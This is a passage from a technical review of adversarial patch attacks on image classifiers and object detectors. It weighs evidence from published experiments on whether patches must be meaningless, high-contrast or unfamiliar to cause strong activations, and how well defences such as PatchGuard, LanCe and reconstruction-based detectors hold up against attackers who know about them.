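A pattern can cause unusually strong activations without extreme colours or a confined location, as long as the attacker optimises it to affect many images. This complicates the claim that patches cause large activations because their colours are unrestricted. Co and colleagues optimised five of these faint perturbations, each for a different target class, and limited the change in each colour value to 10 steps out of 255. The perturbations made ResNet-50 choose the target class in 71% to 86% of photographs. HyperNeuron still distinguished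 the attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one.

Co and colleagues report a trade-off between how many images a perturbation fools and how well it evades HyperNeuron, even for attackers who know about the detector. Perturbations with a low detection AUC generally fooled fewer images. The relationship isn't strict, though, because the most successful perturbation among the five target classes, "jigsaw puzzle", also had the lowest AUC.

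### Real objects also need strong responses

Real objects also cause strong responses, so removing the strongest response from every image can reduce accuracy on clean ones. Digital watermarking, an early defence, looks for a dense region of pixels with unusually high influence on the output and masks it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it often masked the most important part of the real object, which reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 76.1% to 42.4% for ResNet-50 and from 77.9% to 35.6% for Inception-V3.

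Under a defence-aware attack, ResNet-50 with this defence still classified 32.3% of images correctly, about three quarters of its clean score. The masking countered many patches but couldn't distinguish them from objects. This is only indirect evidence about activations, because the method measures a pixel's influence on the output, and a strong activation can have little influence if its class weights are small.

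*PatchGuard* tested this more directly on clean ImageNette photographs. It set negative local logits to zero and capped positive ones at 5, far below the values that patches produce.

| Network | Receptive field in pixels | No limits | Logits between 0 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 483 × 483 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 97.2% | 94.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 95.9% | 87.9% |
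| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 92.5% | 73.8% |

Setting negative logits to zero had almost no effect by itself, so the cap caused most of the loss. With a smaller receptive field, fewer positions support the correct class, and the network depends more on large logits at those positions. However, this test has only ten classes, which makes it much easier than ImageNet.

The accuracy lost by removing strong evidence also depends on the method. *PatchGuard* deletes the strongest window for every class. Because the wrong classes lose their best evidence along with the true one, BagNet loses only about two points of accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. The same masking lowered clean accuracy more on the ordinary ResNet-50 that Yu and colleagues tested, from 76.1% to 67.0%.

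Clipping lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs by only 2.8 points, although it shortened long vectors in those photographs too. It preserves each vector's direction, so the object's features still contribute to the classification, and the limit adjusts to the strength of the rest of the image. But clipping doesn't help when the object itself produces a weak response. In one photograph of chocolate sauce, clipping shortened the patch's vectors, but the network still chose the wrong class. Yu and colleagues suggest that the sauce had too little texture to produce long feature vectors.

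## Whether a patch must be meaningless to succeed

Xu and colleagues attributed the strength of a patch to colours and shapes that don't have to depict anything. But calling such a pattern "non-semantic" can mean four different things:

- people recognise no object in it;
- it is unlike the images that the network learned from;
- it is full of fine detail and sharp edges, also called high spatial frequencies;
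- someone optimised it against the network.

An ordinary adversarial patch usually has all four properties, so comparing patches with photographs cannot show which property causes the large activations. Inputs with only some of the properties are more informative.

| Input | Unrecognisable to people | Unlike the training data | High frequencies | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
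| Photograph of an unknown kind of object | No | Yes | Ordinary | No |
| Natural-looking patch | No | Partly | Varies | Yes |
| Low-contrast patch | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

Random noise is like an adversarial patch in every way except that it isn't optimised, and it makes a poor patch. When Saha and colleagues put noise in the corner of the image, YOLOv2's score hardly changed, whereas an optimised patch in the same place lowered it by about 20 points. This result concerns only the detector's output, so noise might still cause large activations inside the network that don't favour any particular answer.

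### Unfamiliar images usually activate a network weakly

Research on open-set recognition provides evidence about the activations themselves. It aims to detect when a photograph shows something outside the classes a network has learned. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which computes a familiarity score for each input and treats low-scoring inputs as novel. One common score is the highest softmax probability.

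Some methods for detecting novel images treat weak network responses as a sign of unfamiliar content. They would fail if unfamiliar content generally produced strong responses, because novel images would then score as more familiar than known ones. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Dietterich and Guyer proposed that these methods work by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs may have neurons for fur and ears, few of which respond to a bicycle.

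*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports that images about which a network is uncertain have shorter feature vectors. One reason is the training loss, which is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. Ignoring the constants $b_c$, doubling the length of a feature vector doubles every difference between logits. If the network favours one of two classes by a logit difference of 2, doubling the vector raises that class's probability from 88% to 98%. The loss then falls from 0.13 to 0.02 if the favoured class is correct, but rises from 2.13 to 4.02 if it is wrong. Doubling the vector therefore reduces the expected loss only if the network is right more than about 95% of the time, so training keeps the vectors of ambiguous images short.

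The same work found that the feature norm alone was a very good indicator of novelty. Images from new classes tend to produce smaller activations, which is nearly the opposite of what Xu and colleagues' explanation would predict if unfamiliarity caused large ones.

A network may have responded to something new even when its feature vector is short. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that the small class weights a network learns suppress information that would help it recognise unfamiliar objects. Their method combines the features before and after multiplication by these weights, and removing either part made it worse at recognising novel classes. An attacker therefore needs a large activation in features that have substantial weights for the target class.

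### Why some unfamiliar images cause unusually high activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) seems to contradict the familiarity hypothesis, because it reports abnormally high activations on unfamiliar photographs. Sun, Guo and Li tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with four sets of images from categories that don't overlap with its classes. In the layer before the class scores, every unit had nearly the same average activation on familiar images. On unfamiliar images the averages varied much more, and some were sharply higher.

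To test whether these peaks mattered, Sun and colleagues replaced every activation $h_k$ in that layer with

$$\min(h_k, c)$$

and left the network's weights unchanged. They set the detection threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar images it also accepted.

| Cap $c$ | Share of ordinary activations below the cap | Unfamiliar images accepted | Accuracy on familiar images |
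|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 2.25 | 99% | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 1.00 | 90% | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 0.50 | 65% | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Capping only the highest 1% of ordinary values cut the errors by about 14 percentage points, so the peaks were making unfamiliar images look familiar. A very low cap also removed the evidence that distinguishes known classes from one another.

Both findings can hold because a feature vector can have a few high activations and still have a small norm. Suppose a familiar image gives all 2,048 features an activation of 0.5, for a norm of about 22.6. If an unfamiliar image gives 20 features an activation of 3 and the rest 0.2, its norm is only about 16.2. The data from Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. Their score rises with the logits, and before any capping, a familiar image scored higher than an unfamiliar one in about 86% of random pairs.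 So unfamiliar images still had weaker outputs overall.

A lack of recognisable content doesn't seem to cause the peaks. People can easily tell what most of these photographs show, and the categories are new only to the network. One of the four sets consists of textures, which come closest to patterns without an object. If the absence of an object caused the peaks, capping should have helped most on this set. With ResNet-50 it helped least, reducing the share of accepted textures from 53.7% to 47.3%, compared with a drop from 55.7% to 20.4% for the nature photographs of iNaturalist. With a second network, MobileNet-v2, it helped most on textures, so the two networks show no consistent pattern.

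Sun and colleagues also found a similar skew in activations for images of random noise, so individual activations can rise above their usual level without optimisation. But there is no reason to expect the peaks caused by noise to favour one chosen class, whereas the long vectors that Yu and colleagues measured under a patch favoured "toaster" on almost every photograph. Optimisation selects the combination of features whose large response raises the target class's score.

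The difference between familiar and unfamiliar images was also smaller in early layers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to early neurons detecting simple patterns that occur in all kinds of images.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

If a patch had to be unrecognisable, making it look like something would disable it. Brown and colleagues tested this with disguised patches. One way to disguise a patch is to start from an ordinary picture $p_{\text{orig}}$ and limit how far each colour value may move from it:

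$$\lVert p - p_{\text{orig}} \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

"Adversarial Patch" disguises a patch as tie-dye by penalising its distance from a tie-dye pattern and applying a peace-sign mask during training. The paper reports that its disguised patches kept much of their power to fool the classifier, though it shows the success rates only as curves.

People recognise the tie-dye pattern and the peace sign, but neither has anything to do with toasters. A patch can therefore succeed with content that people recognise, even if that content doesn't depict the class the network outputs. Recognisable content isn't enough for success, however, since the control picture of a real toaster depicted the right class and performed poorly.

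Zheng and colleagues measured how much strength an attack loses when the patch must look natural, comparing five kinds of patch that hide people from object detectors. Three kinds, TC-EGA, DM-NAP and GNAP, came from generative models, which are networks that produce new pictures, but only DM-NAP and GNAP look natural. For those two, the attacker searches among the realistic pictures that the generative model can produce. The table gives the detectors' average precision for people, so a lower score means a stronger attack. SAC and NutNet are defences that find and remove patches.

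| Attack | Natural-looking | No defence | With SAC | With NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | No | 33.9 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | No | 36.6 | 48.8 | 68.0 |
| TC-EGA | No | 44.4 | 58.8 | 80.2 |
| DM-NAP | Yes | 71.2 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| GNAP | Yes | 73.5 | 73.5 | 80.5 |

The natural-looking patches were much weaker. Undefended detectors scored roughly twice as high against them as against AdvPatch and T-SEA. Defences were less effective against the natural-looking patches, and SAC improved the score by at most 0.2 points. Even so, with five of the six defences in this comparison, detectors scored higher against both natural-looking patches than against any of the other three.

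DM-NAP and GNAP may lose some of their effectiveness because of the particular generative models they use. The attacker can choose only from images the model can produce, which may exclude a strong patch that people would accept as natural. The figures for these two methods therefore don't set a limit on how well other natural-looking patches could work.

#### Four camouflage colours

A different constraint, requiring the pattern to look like camouflage, barely weakened the attack. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared two patterns that cover all of a person's clothing. AdvTexture could use any colours but had to be tileable, while AdvCaT had to look like camouflage and use only four camouflage colours. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 96.2 on ordinary photographs, 0.21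 against AdvTexture and 0.32 against AdvCaT.

On detectors that had been trained to resist small perturbations, the camouflage was less effective against one and more effective against the other two:

| Adversarially trained detector | Score under AdvTexture | Score under AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| FCOS | 30.1 | 18.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 57.4 | 51.4 |

This is direct evidence that an attack doesn't need unrestricted colours. However, the tests used computer-rendered people, and patterns covering whole garments can influence many more positions in a feature map than a small patch can. A response spread over more positions doesn't have to be as strong, as the pooling arithmetic for classifiers showed, so a small patch confined to four colours might lose more of its effectiveness.

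#### Patches that blend into the photograph

Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, made small patches that resemble the part of the photograph they replace. For each photograph they trained a series of generators, from coarse to fine. Each generator minimised a weighted sum of four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha L_{\text{realism}} + \beta L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \gamma L_{\text{smoothness}}$$

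The first term rewards misclassification. The second comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish patched images from originals. The third keeps the patch similar to the pixels it covers, and the last penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Bai and colleagues trained the patches to fool Inception-V3 and also tested them on networks they had not used to train the patches. The patches covered less than 2% of the image, and an attack counted as a success if the network predicted any wrong class.

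| Patch | Inception-V3 | MNASNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' method | 56.9% | 72.6% | 97.2% |
| LaVAN | 48.3% | 83.3% | 99.0% |
| PS-GAN, an earlier generative method | 88.0% | 83.5% | 99.5% |
| Inconspicuous patch | 99.6% | 83.7% | 99.3% |

The apparent advantage of patches that blend in may come from how they were fitted and placed. Bai and colleagues fitted each patch to a single photograph and put it on the region that mattered most to the network's prediction, while Brown and colleagues' method produces one patch for all photographs and locations. On GoogLeNet, four very different kinds of patch all had success rates above 97%, which suggests a shared cause, such as hiding the most informative part of the object. Photographs that the network misclassified without a patch would also count as successes. Bai and colleagues don't report what a blank square in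 the same place would do.

The disguise worked reasonably well. In an online survey with 102 responses, people marked 37% of images with inconspicuous patches as altered, compared with 94% for Brown and colleagues' method and 12% for untouched photographs. The inconspicuous patches still changed some pixel values by as much as 200 of 255 steps, so a large change can look natural if it fits its surroundings.

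In a physical test on five traffic signs under real lighting, printed patches reduced the number of correctly classified photographs from 67 to 34 out of 75. A second set, optimised to produce the class "pole", succeeded in 26 of 75. The second result is harder to explain by occlusion, because covering part of a sign would not obviously make a network classify it as a pole.

#### Meaningful in the wrong place

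A natural-looking patch may still be meaningless in relation to its surroundings. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this semantic independence in *PAD* and argue that it applies to all adversarial patches, whatever they look like. For example, a picture of a dog printed on a coat is recognisable, but the coat gives no clue to what the picture shows.

They measure the relationship between two neighbouring regions, $A$ and $B$, by their mutual information:

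$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the pixels in $A$, and $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $B$ is known. *PAD* calculates this for each window of the image and its neighbours. It combines the result with a second clue, which is that a patch often comes from a different source than the photograph and so reacts differently to compression.

Independence from the surroundings helps locate a patch, but it cannot explain why the patch causes strong activations, because an ordinary poster or printed T-shirt is just as independent of its surroundings. Mutual information between pixel values is also only a rough proxy for meaning. When Zheng and colleagues tested *PAD* on photographs of printed patches, it found the patches but also tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them.

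### Pasted pictures of real objects

Some attacks use unaltered pictures of objects. The *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses feature visualisation to map the features that an image classifier responds to. It compares the features that the network associated with grey whales and great white sharks, and the shark features included something that resembled the stitching on a baseball. Pasting a picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify the image as a great white shark.

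In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues turned this into a more systematic search. They made patches by altering the internal variables of an image generator instead of individual pixels, which gave the patches object-like features. They used these patches to predict which real objects might cause a particular error, and pasting in pictures of those objects caused some of the predicted errors.

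The baseball has none of the four properties of a "non-semantic" pattern. People recognise it, baseballs are an ImageNet class, it has no unusual fine detail, and nobody optimised its pixels. It succeeds because the network uses a feature that baseballs and sharks share. A pasted region therefore does not have to be meaningless to mislead a classifier.

Pasted pictures of objects show that a patch can succeed with an ordinary feature, but they are far less powerful than optimised patches. The whale and the shark are already similar, so the baseball needs only a small effect to change the classification from one to the other. Someone also had to search for a suitable picture, which is a weak form of optimisation over objects instead of pixels. Brown and colleagues' toaster picture, chosen without that search, was far less effective than their optimised patch at making networks report a toaster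 in arbitrary photographs.

### Sharp edges and fine detail

High spatial frequencies are a plausible cause of large activations, because a sharp, high-contrast edge directly raises the sums in the first layer. Several defences rely on this, including local gradient smoothing, which smooths regions with abrupt pixel changes and is included in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. Yu and colleagues tested this defence against attacks that included the smoothing step in their optimisation.

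| Network | Clean accuracy with smoothing | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 75.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 65.3% | 4.7% | 10.5% |

The smoothing lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 6 points and gave it almost no protection. Yu and colleagues conclude that a patch doesn't need sharper variation than the rest of the image. By itself, the result might instead mean that a strong enough sharp pattern can survive the smoothing, which only dampens sharp regions. But Zheng and colleagues found that attackers can bypass the method by making their patches smoother, which supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion.

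Zheng and colleagues contrast smoothing with two other defences. Z-Mask detects unusually strong activations, while Jedi detects regions with high entropy, whose pixel values are hard to predict. They report that attacks on these defences are less effective because suppressing either property also weakens the patch. If that holds generally, complexity matters more to a patch than sharpness, since a busy pattern can have high entropy without abrupt edges.

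#### Frequency compared with data distribution

Many researchers have said that natural-looking patches succeed against defences because of their high frequencies, which supposedly blend in better with the scene. Zheng and colleagues measured these frequencies and found little difference between natural-looking patches and the others. They also compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a trained network. The three less natural kinds of patch were close to one another, and the natural-looking ones were further away.

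Defences seem to miss natural-looking patches because these come from a different distribution than the patches the defences were built for. Retraining the SAC defence on a larger variety of patches supported this explanation. The score under the DM-NAP attack rose from 68.5 to 76.5, and under AdvCloak, an attack left out of the training set, it rose from 4.2 to 71.3.

This finding is about detecting patches, and the distribution it refers to is that of the defence's example patches, not the photographs used to train the attacked network. It therefore rules out one popular claim about frequency but doesn't show that unfamiliarity makes a patch strong.

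#### A patch with almost no contrast

Zhang and colleagues examined frequencies with a wavelet transform, which separates an image into details of different sizes. It takes each block of 2 × 2 pixels, with values $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, and computes three differences and a sum:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d)$$

The differences capture detail between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals. The sums form a smaller version of the image, and repeating the calculation on it captures coarser detail. Five repetitions reach structures about 32 pixels across.

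One study compared patches and clothing textures optimised against Faster R-CNN with 16 regions of ordinary photographs. The adversarial patterns had significantly more detail at each of the five finest levels, and at the sixth the patch had about as much as the photographs. Adversarial patches therefore have unusually strong detail at both fine and coarse scales, not just at high frequencies. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Zheng and colleagues, who compared one kind of patch with another.

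Zhang and colleagues then built a defence that blurs any region whose detail exceeds a threshold, and attacked it with a patch designed to stay below that threshold. They kept every pixel close to mid-grey, between 0.415 and 0.585 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting patch had less detail than the ordinary photographs but still reduced the score for detecting people to 58.8.

| Condition | Score for detecting people |
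|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 96.2 |
| Patch with the full range, no defence | 37.0 |
| Patch with 17% of the range, with the blurring defence | 58.8 |

The low-contrast patch lowered the score by about 63% as much as the unrestricted one. It was designed to avoid triggering the defence's blurring, and the defence left the score on clean images unchanged, so the two attacks are roughly comparable. Part of the drop could come from the patch covering some of the person's body, since the comparison includes no plain grey square. With that reservation, this is some of the clearest evidence on Xu and colleagues' premise. Extreme colours and strong contrast make a patch more effective, but an optimised pattern can cause much of the drop without either.

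How much contrast a patch needs depends on the network's training. Zhang and colleagues also used a version of Faster R-CNN trained on images with perturbations of up to 8 of 255 colour steps. Patches optimised against this detector had more detail than ordinary photographs at all six levels. When they combined this detector with the blurring defence, the low-contrast patch reduced the score only to 92.7. An ordinary network responds to faint patterns as well as strong ones, so an attacker can succeed with either. Training against faint patterns leaves the attacker with the strong ones, which are easier to detect.

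Zhang and colleagues give an incomplete mathematical reason for combining the two defences. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the detail at level $i$ cannot change by more than $2^i\varepsilon$. They then infer the converse, that a pattern with little detail must change the pixels only slightly, which the proof does not cover. A uniform grey square has $a = b = c = d$, so all three differences are zero, yet on a black coat it changes every pixel by half the range. The proof therefore does not guarantee the strong experimental result against the low-contrast patch.

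Sharp detail does matter to some patches. Zhang and colleagues smoothed videos of people wearing adversarial clothes made without knowledge of the defence. Smoothing raised the score from 5.9 to 98.8 for the more natural-looking camouflage pattern, which depended on sharp edges. The score stayed below 1 for the conspicuous AdvTexture pattern, which did not depend on them.

### Patterns that may be meaningful to the network

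A pattern can be meaningless to people and still carry information about the class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the correct label, both in the training data and in new photographs. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns because they improve its predictions.

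Their definition makes this precise. Take two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1, and let a feature $f(x)$ be any number computed from the image. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is non-robust if a small perturbation $\delta$, chosen to do the most harm, destroys that relationship:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] < 0$$

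Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. They altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that an existing network would assign it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with cats labelled "deer", for example. The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the perturbations had been arbitrary flaws of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

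The network trained on the perturbed images classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly when the false labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every class received the label of the next class on the list. A network that learned what cats look like from these images would call them all "deer", so anything visible in the images pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, because the perturbations contained useful information about the correct classes that was available nowhere else in the training data.

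If this also holds for patches, it would undermine the claim that a network fails to distinguish meaningful from meaningless input. The network's strong activations would be correct responses to real evidence for "toaster" that is more concentrated than in any photograph. Its error would be relying on evidence that is easy to forge.

Later work has qualified the result. Goh (2019) found that, with random labels, the perturbations also carried a little robust information about the new class, which may have raised the 63.3%. The stricter version largely avoids this problem. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the real classes. So adversarial examples don't have to exploit useful features, though they can. Li, Wang and colleagues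 (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained by methods that don't rely on labels, which suggests that the features' usefulness is partly specific to training with labels.

Some evidence supports extending the idea to patches. Brown and colleagues' patches also worked on a network that had not been used to optimise them, as one would expect if different networks learn the same predictive patterns from the same photographs. Nguyen and colleagues' "starfish" had the colours of a starfish in water, which are real, if superficial, evidence for the class.

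The definition of a non-robust feature depends on small perturbations, but a patch is not restricted to those. Within its area, it can contain a strong version of any feature, including robust ones such as an object's colour and outline. Networks trained to resist small perturbations provide a test, because they should rely much less on non-robust features. If patches worked only through such features, this training should largely stop them.

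A patch doesn't have to be meaningless to succeed. Zhang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with patches covering 10% of the image. The patches produced the target class in 24% of images for "throne", 44% for "tench", 67% for "balloon", 68% for "umbrella" and 84% for "teddy bear". Features that withstand small perturbations must account for at least part of this success, unless the training left many non-robust features in place. The large differences between classes also suggest that some objects have strong features that fit into a small area, as Karmon and colleagues suspected when their "baseball" patch did much better than their "volcano" patch.

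Adapting Ilyas and colleagues' experiment to patches would test the idea more directly. Researchers could paste many different "toaster" patches onto photographs of other things, label the images "toaster", and do the same for other classes. They could then train a new network on these images and see whether it recognises real toasters. The patches would have to vary a great deal, or the network could memorise them. Success would indicate that the patches contain real evidence for their class, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have learned the patches' style instead of the features they share with toasters.

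## Whether networks lack a check on meaning

Xu and colleagues' remaining premise is that a network cannot check whether a strong activation comes from a meaningful source. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a check. A check could be a neuron that activates only when its input is meaningful, or a tendency of the network to give less weight to a strong local response that the rest of the image doesn't support. The most demanding kind is a separate step that compares the predicted class with the evidence for it.

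Individual neurons probably don't contain a check on meaning. A neuron measures how well its input matches a pattern, and even macaque neurons can respond most strongly to synthetic images that depict nothing.

The architecture of an ordinary classifier shows, without any experiment, that it has no verification step. ResNet-50 computes in one direction, from pixels to logits, and does not then check whether the region that produced "toaster" looks like a toaster. But the lack of this step explains the success of patches only if adding it would stop them.

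The dispute is over whether convolutional networks discount a feature when the features that should accompany it are missing. They could in principle, because their deeper filters combine neighbouring positions and can have negative weights. Such a filter could respond less to the texture of a toaster when the outline of one is missing. However, the discounting would have to happen before global average pooling, which weights every position equally whether or not it agrees with the others. Training would also have to reward discounting, and ordinary photographs probably provide little such reward because they seldom contain overwhelming evidence for a wrong class.

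### Self-verification in *LanCe*

*LanCe* adds a verification step to an existing network. For images, Xu and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. The network classifies the image.
2. The defence adds up all the activations at each position of the final feature map and finds the position with the highest total.
3. It crops the corresponding region from the image.
4. It applies a Fourier transform, which describes the crop as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and converts the result into a pattern of black and white pixels.
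5. It compares this with a reference pattern for the predicted class, taken from a standard dataset.
6. If the two differ too much, it replaces each pixel of the region with the average of its eight neighbours and classifies the image again.

The comparison uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pixels that are white in both patterns divided by the number that are white in at least one. If $P$ is the set of white pixels for the crop and $E$ the set for the predicted class, the inconsistency is

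$$D = 1 - \frac{|P \cap E|}{|P \cup E|}$$

The defence reports an attack when $D$ exceeds 0.46, so two patterns with the same number of white pixels must share at least about 70% of them to pass.

Xu and colleagues made patches using Inception-V3 and tested them on that network and two others. The check detected 91% of attacks on Inception-V3, 90% on VGG-16 and 89% on ResNet-18. Repairing the images raised accuracy from about 10% to 90%, 91.5% and 91%, respectively.

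These figures cannot be accuracies on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Labarbarie and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 70% for ResNet-18 on clean photographs, and a repair should not make a network more accurate than it was without an attack. Xu and colleagues may have used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, or a small set of classes, but they don't say.

They also don't give the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that the detector flags. A detector that flags every image detects 100% of attacks, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

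*LanCe* also does not test a defence-aware attack, which can change the results considerably. In its evaluation, the baseline, a digital watermarking defence, restored Inception-V3's accuracy to 88%. When Yu and colleagues later attacked the watermarking defence on the same network with defence-aware patches, accuracy was 32.4%, largely because the defence often masked real objects. *LanCe* might hold up better, but its published results cannot show that.

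#### Frequencies are not meaning

The more basic objection is that the procedure compares frequency content. Xu and colleagues chose this because patches contain more fine detail than natural objects. A Fourier transform gives each wave pattern a strength and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. If the black-and-white pattern records only the strengths, as such pictures usually do, then randomly changing the phases would make an image of a toaster unrecognisable but leave its pattern exactly the same. The altered image would pass the check, while an out-of-focus image of a real toaster might fail because it has less fine detail.

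The search for the strongest activation also ignores the predicted class. Xu and colleagues call it class activation mapping, the method Zhou and colleagues used for their heat maps, but their formula leaves out the class weights:

$$A_T(x,y) = \sum_k A_k(x,y)$$

This finds whatever produces the strongest response, which in a clean photograph might be a patterned curtain behind the toaster. The defence would then compare the curtain with the reference for "toaster".

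An attacker who knew about the check could optimise a patch to match the target class's frequencies. Xu and colleagues' assumption about fine detail gives little protection here, because smoother patches already get past local gradient smoothing. Zheng and colleagues found that frequencies don't single out natural-looking patches either.

#### The version for speech

*LanCe*'s second defence, for speech recognition, comes closer to comparing a prediction with its evidence. Xu and colleagues recorded the average activations in the last convolutional layer for each word in the vocabulary. When the network recognises a word, the defence correlates the current activations with that word's average and reports an attack if $1 - r$ exceeds 0.11, where $r$ is the correlation. The value of $1 - r$ was usually below 0.1 for natural recordings and above 0.18 for manipulated ones.

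This version detected 92% to 95% of attacks, depending on the type. To recover the right word, it suppressed the six activations most typical of the wrong word, which raised average accuracy from 8% to 85.8%. The gap between the two ranges suggests that false alarms were uncommon, though Xu and colleagues don't report a rate.

They define the same comparison for images but report no results. The image comparison would be a more relevant test of their explanation than the frequency comparison, because a patch that determines the classification through a few extreme features should produce a different mix of activations from a real toaster. An attacker could still try to reproduce the mix typical of real toasters.

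### Rebuilding the image from the predicted class

A fuller check is to rebuild the input from the network's prediction and see whether the result matches the original. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (Deng, Rahman and Wright, 2020) adapts such a method, which other researchers had developed for faint perturbations.

The classifier produces a separate set of 16 numbers for each class. A second network, the decoder, takes only the numbers for the predicted class and draws an image from them. During training, the two networks learn to make this drawing resemble the input. If a patch makes the classifier read a handwritten 7 as a 0, the decoder should draw something like a 0, which won't match the picture. The defence measures the mismatch as

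$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{rebuilt}} - x \rVert_2}{\text{height} \times \text{width}}$$

and reports an attack when $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold. Deng and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean test images caused false alarms.

They attached decoders to a convolutional network based on AlexNet and to two capsule networks. A capsule is a group of neurons that together represent an object or part, including its pose (position and orientation). Each lower capsule predicts the pose of the larger object it might belong to, and a higher capsule becomes active when many of these predictions agree. For example, a mouth and two eyes in the right arrangement would all predict the same face. Requiring agreement is a built-in form of discounting, because a part whose prediction matches no others should have little influence.

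#### How defence-aware patches fared

The ordinary attack optimised only the target class's lead over the other classes. The defence-aware attack minimised

$$J_{\text{fool}} + \lambda \Delta$$

so the patch also had to be easy to rebuild. Deng and colleagues tried 14 positive values of $\lambda$ and highlighted the one that produced the most undetected errors.

They used three datasets of increasing difficulty: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of successful deceptions that the check caught, calculated from the rates Deng and colleagues report.

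| Dataset | Network | Ordinary patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 65% | 13% |
| MNIST | Capsule | 95% | 78% |
| MNIST | Improved capsule | 95% | 65% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 26% | 25% |
| SVHN | Capsule | 84% | 13% |
| SVHN | Improved capsule | 60% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 24% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsule | 52% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Improved capsule | 35% | 19% |

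The check worked well for capsule networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, even when the attacker knew about it. On CIFAR-10, it missed about four in five successful attacks by defence-aware patches, whichever network it protected. Those patches fooled the network and escaped detection on 29% to 47% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with less than 1% of MNIST images. The result for the convolutional network on MNIST is unreliable, because patches fooled that network on only about two dozen images.

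The difficulty of drawing complex scenes probably explains much of the decline. Deng and colleagues found a larger and more variable mismatch for SVHN and CIFAR-10, perhaps because these images contain backgrounds and sometimes several objects. To keep false alarms at 5%, they had to tolerate a larger mismatch, which made patches harder to detect. A decoder would have even more trouble with ImageNet photographs, and Deng and colleagues say the method still has to scale to them.

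They also used patches covering 40% of the image, because smaller ones were ineffective against these networks. A patch of that size should be unusually easy to detect. A patch covering 5% that differed from the drawing by the same amount per pixel would add only about 35% as much to the distance.

#### Whether fooling and rebuilding conflict

If the check tested meaning, a patch that was easy to rebuild should no longer fool the classifier. The capsule network on CIFAR-10 seems to behave this way. With $\lambda = 10$, patches fooled it on 57% of images and the check flagged 19%. With $\lambda = 100$, the check flagged only 4%, compared with 5% of clean images, but the patches fooled the network on only 6%.

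A very large $\lambda$ also reduces the relative weight of fooling the network in the optimisation, so this drop could have another cause. Deng and colleagues did not test any values between 10 and 100, where a patch might have achieved both goals.

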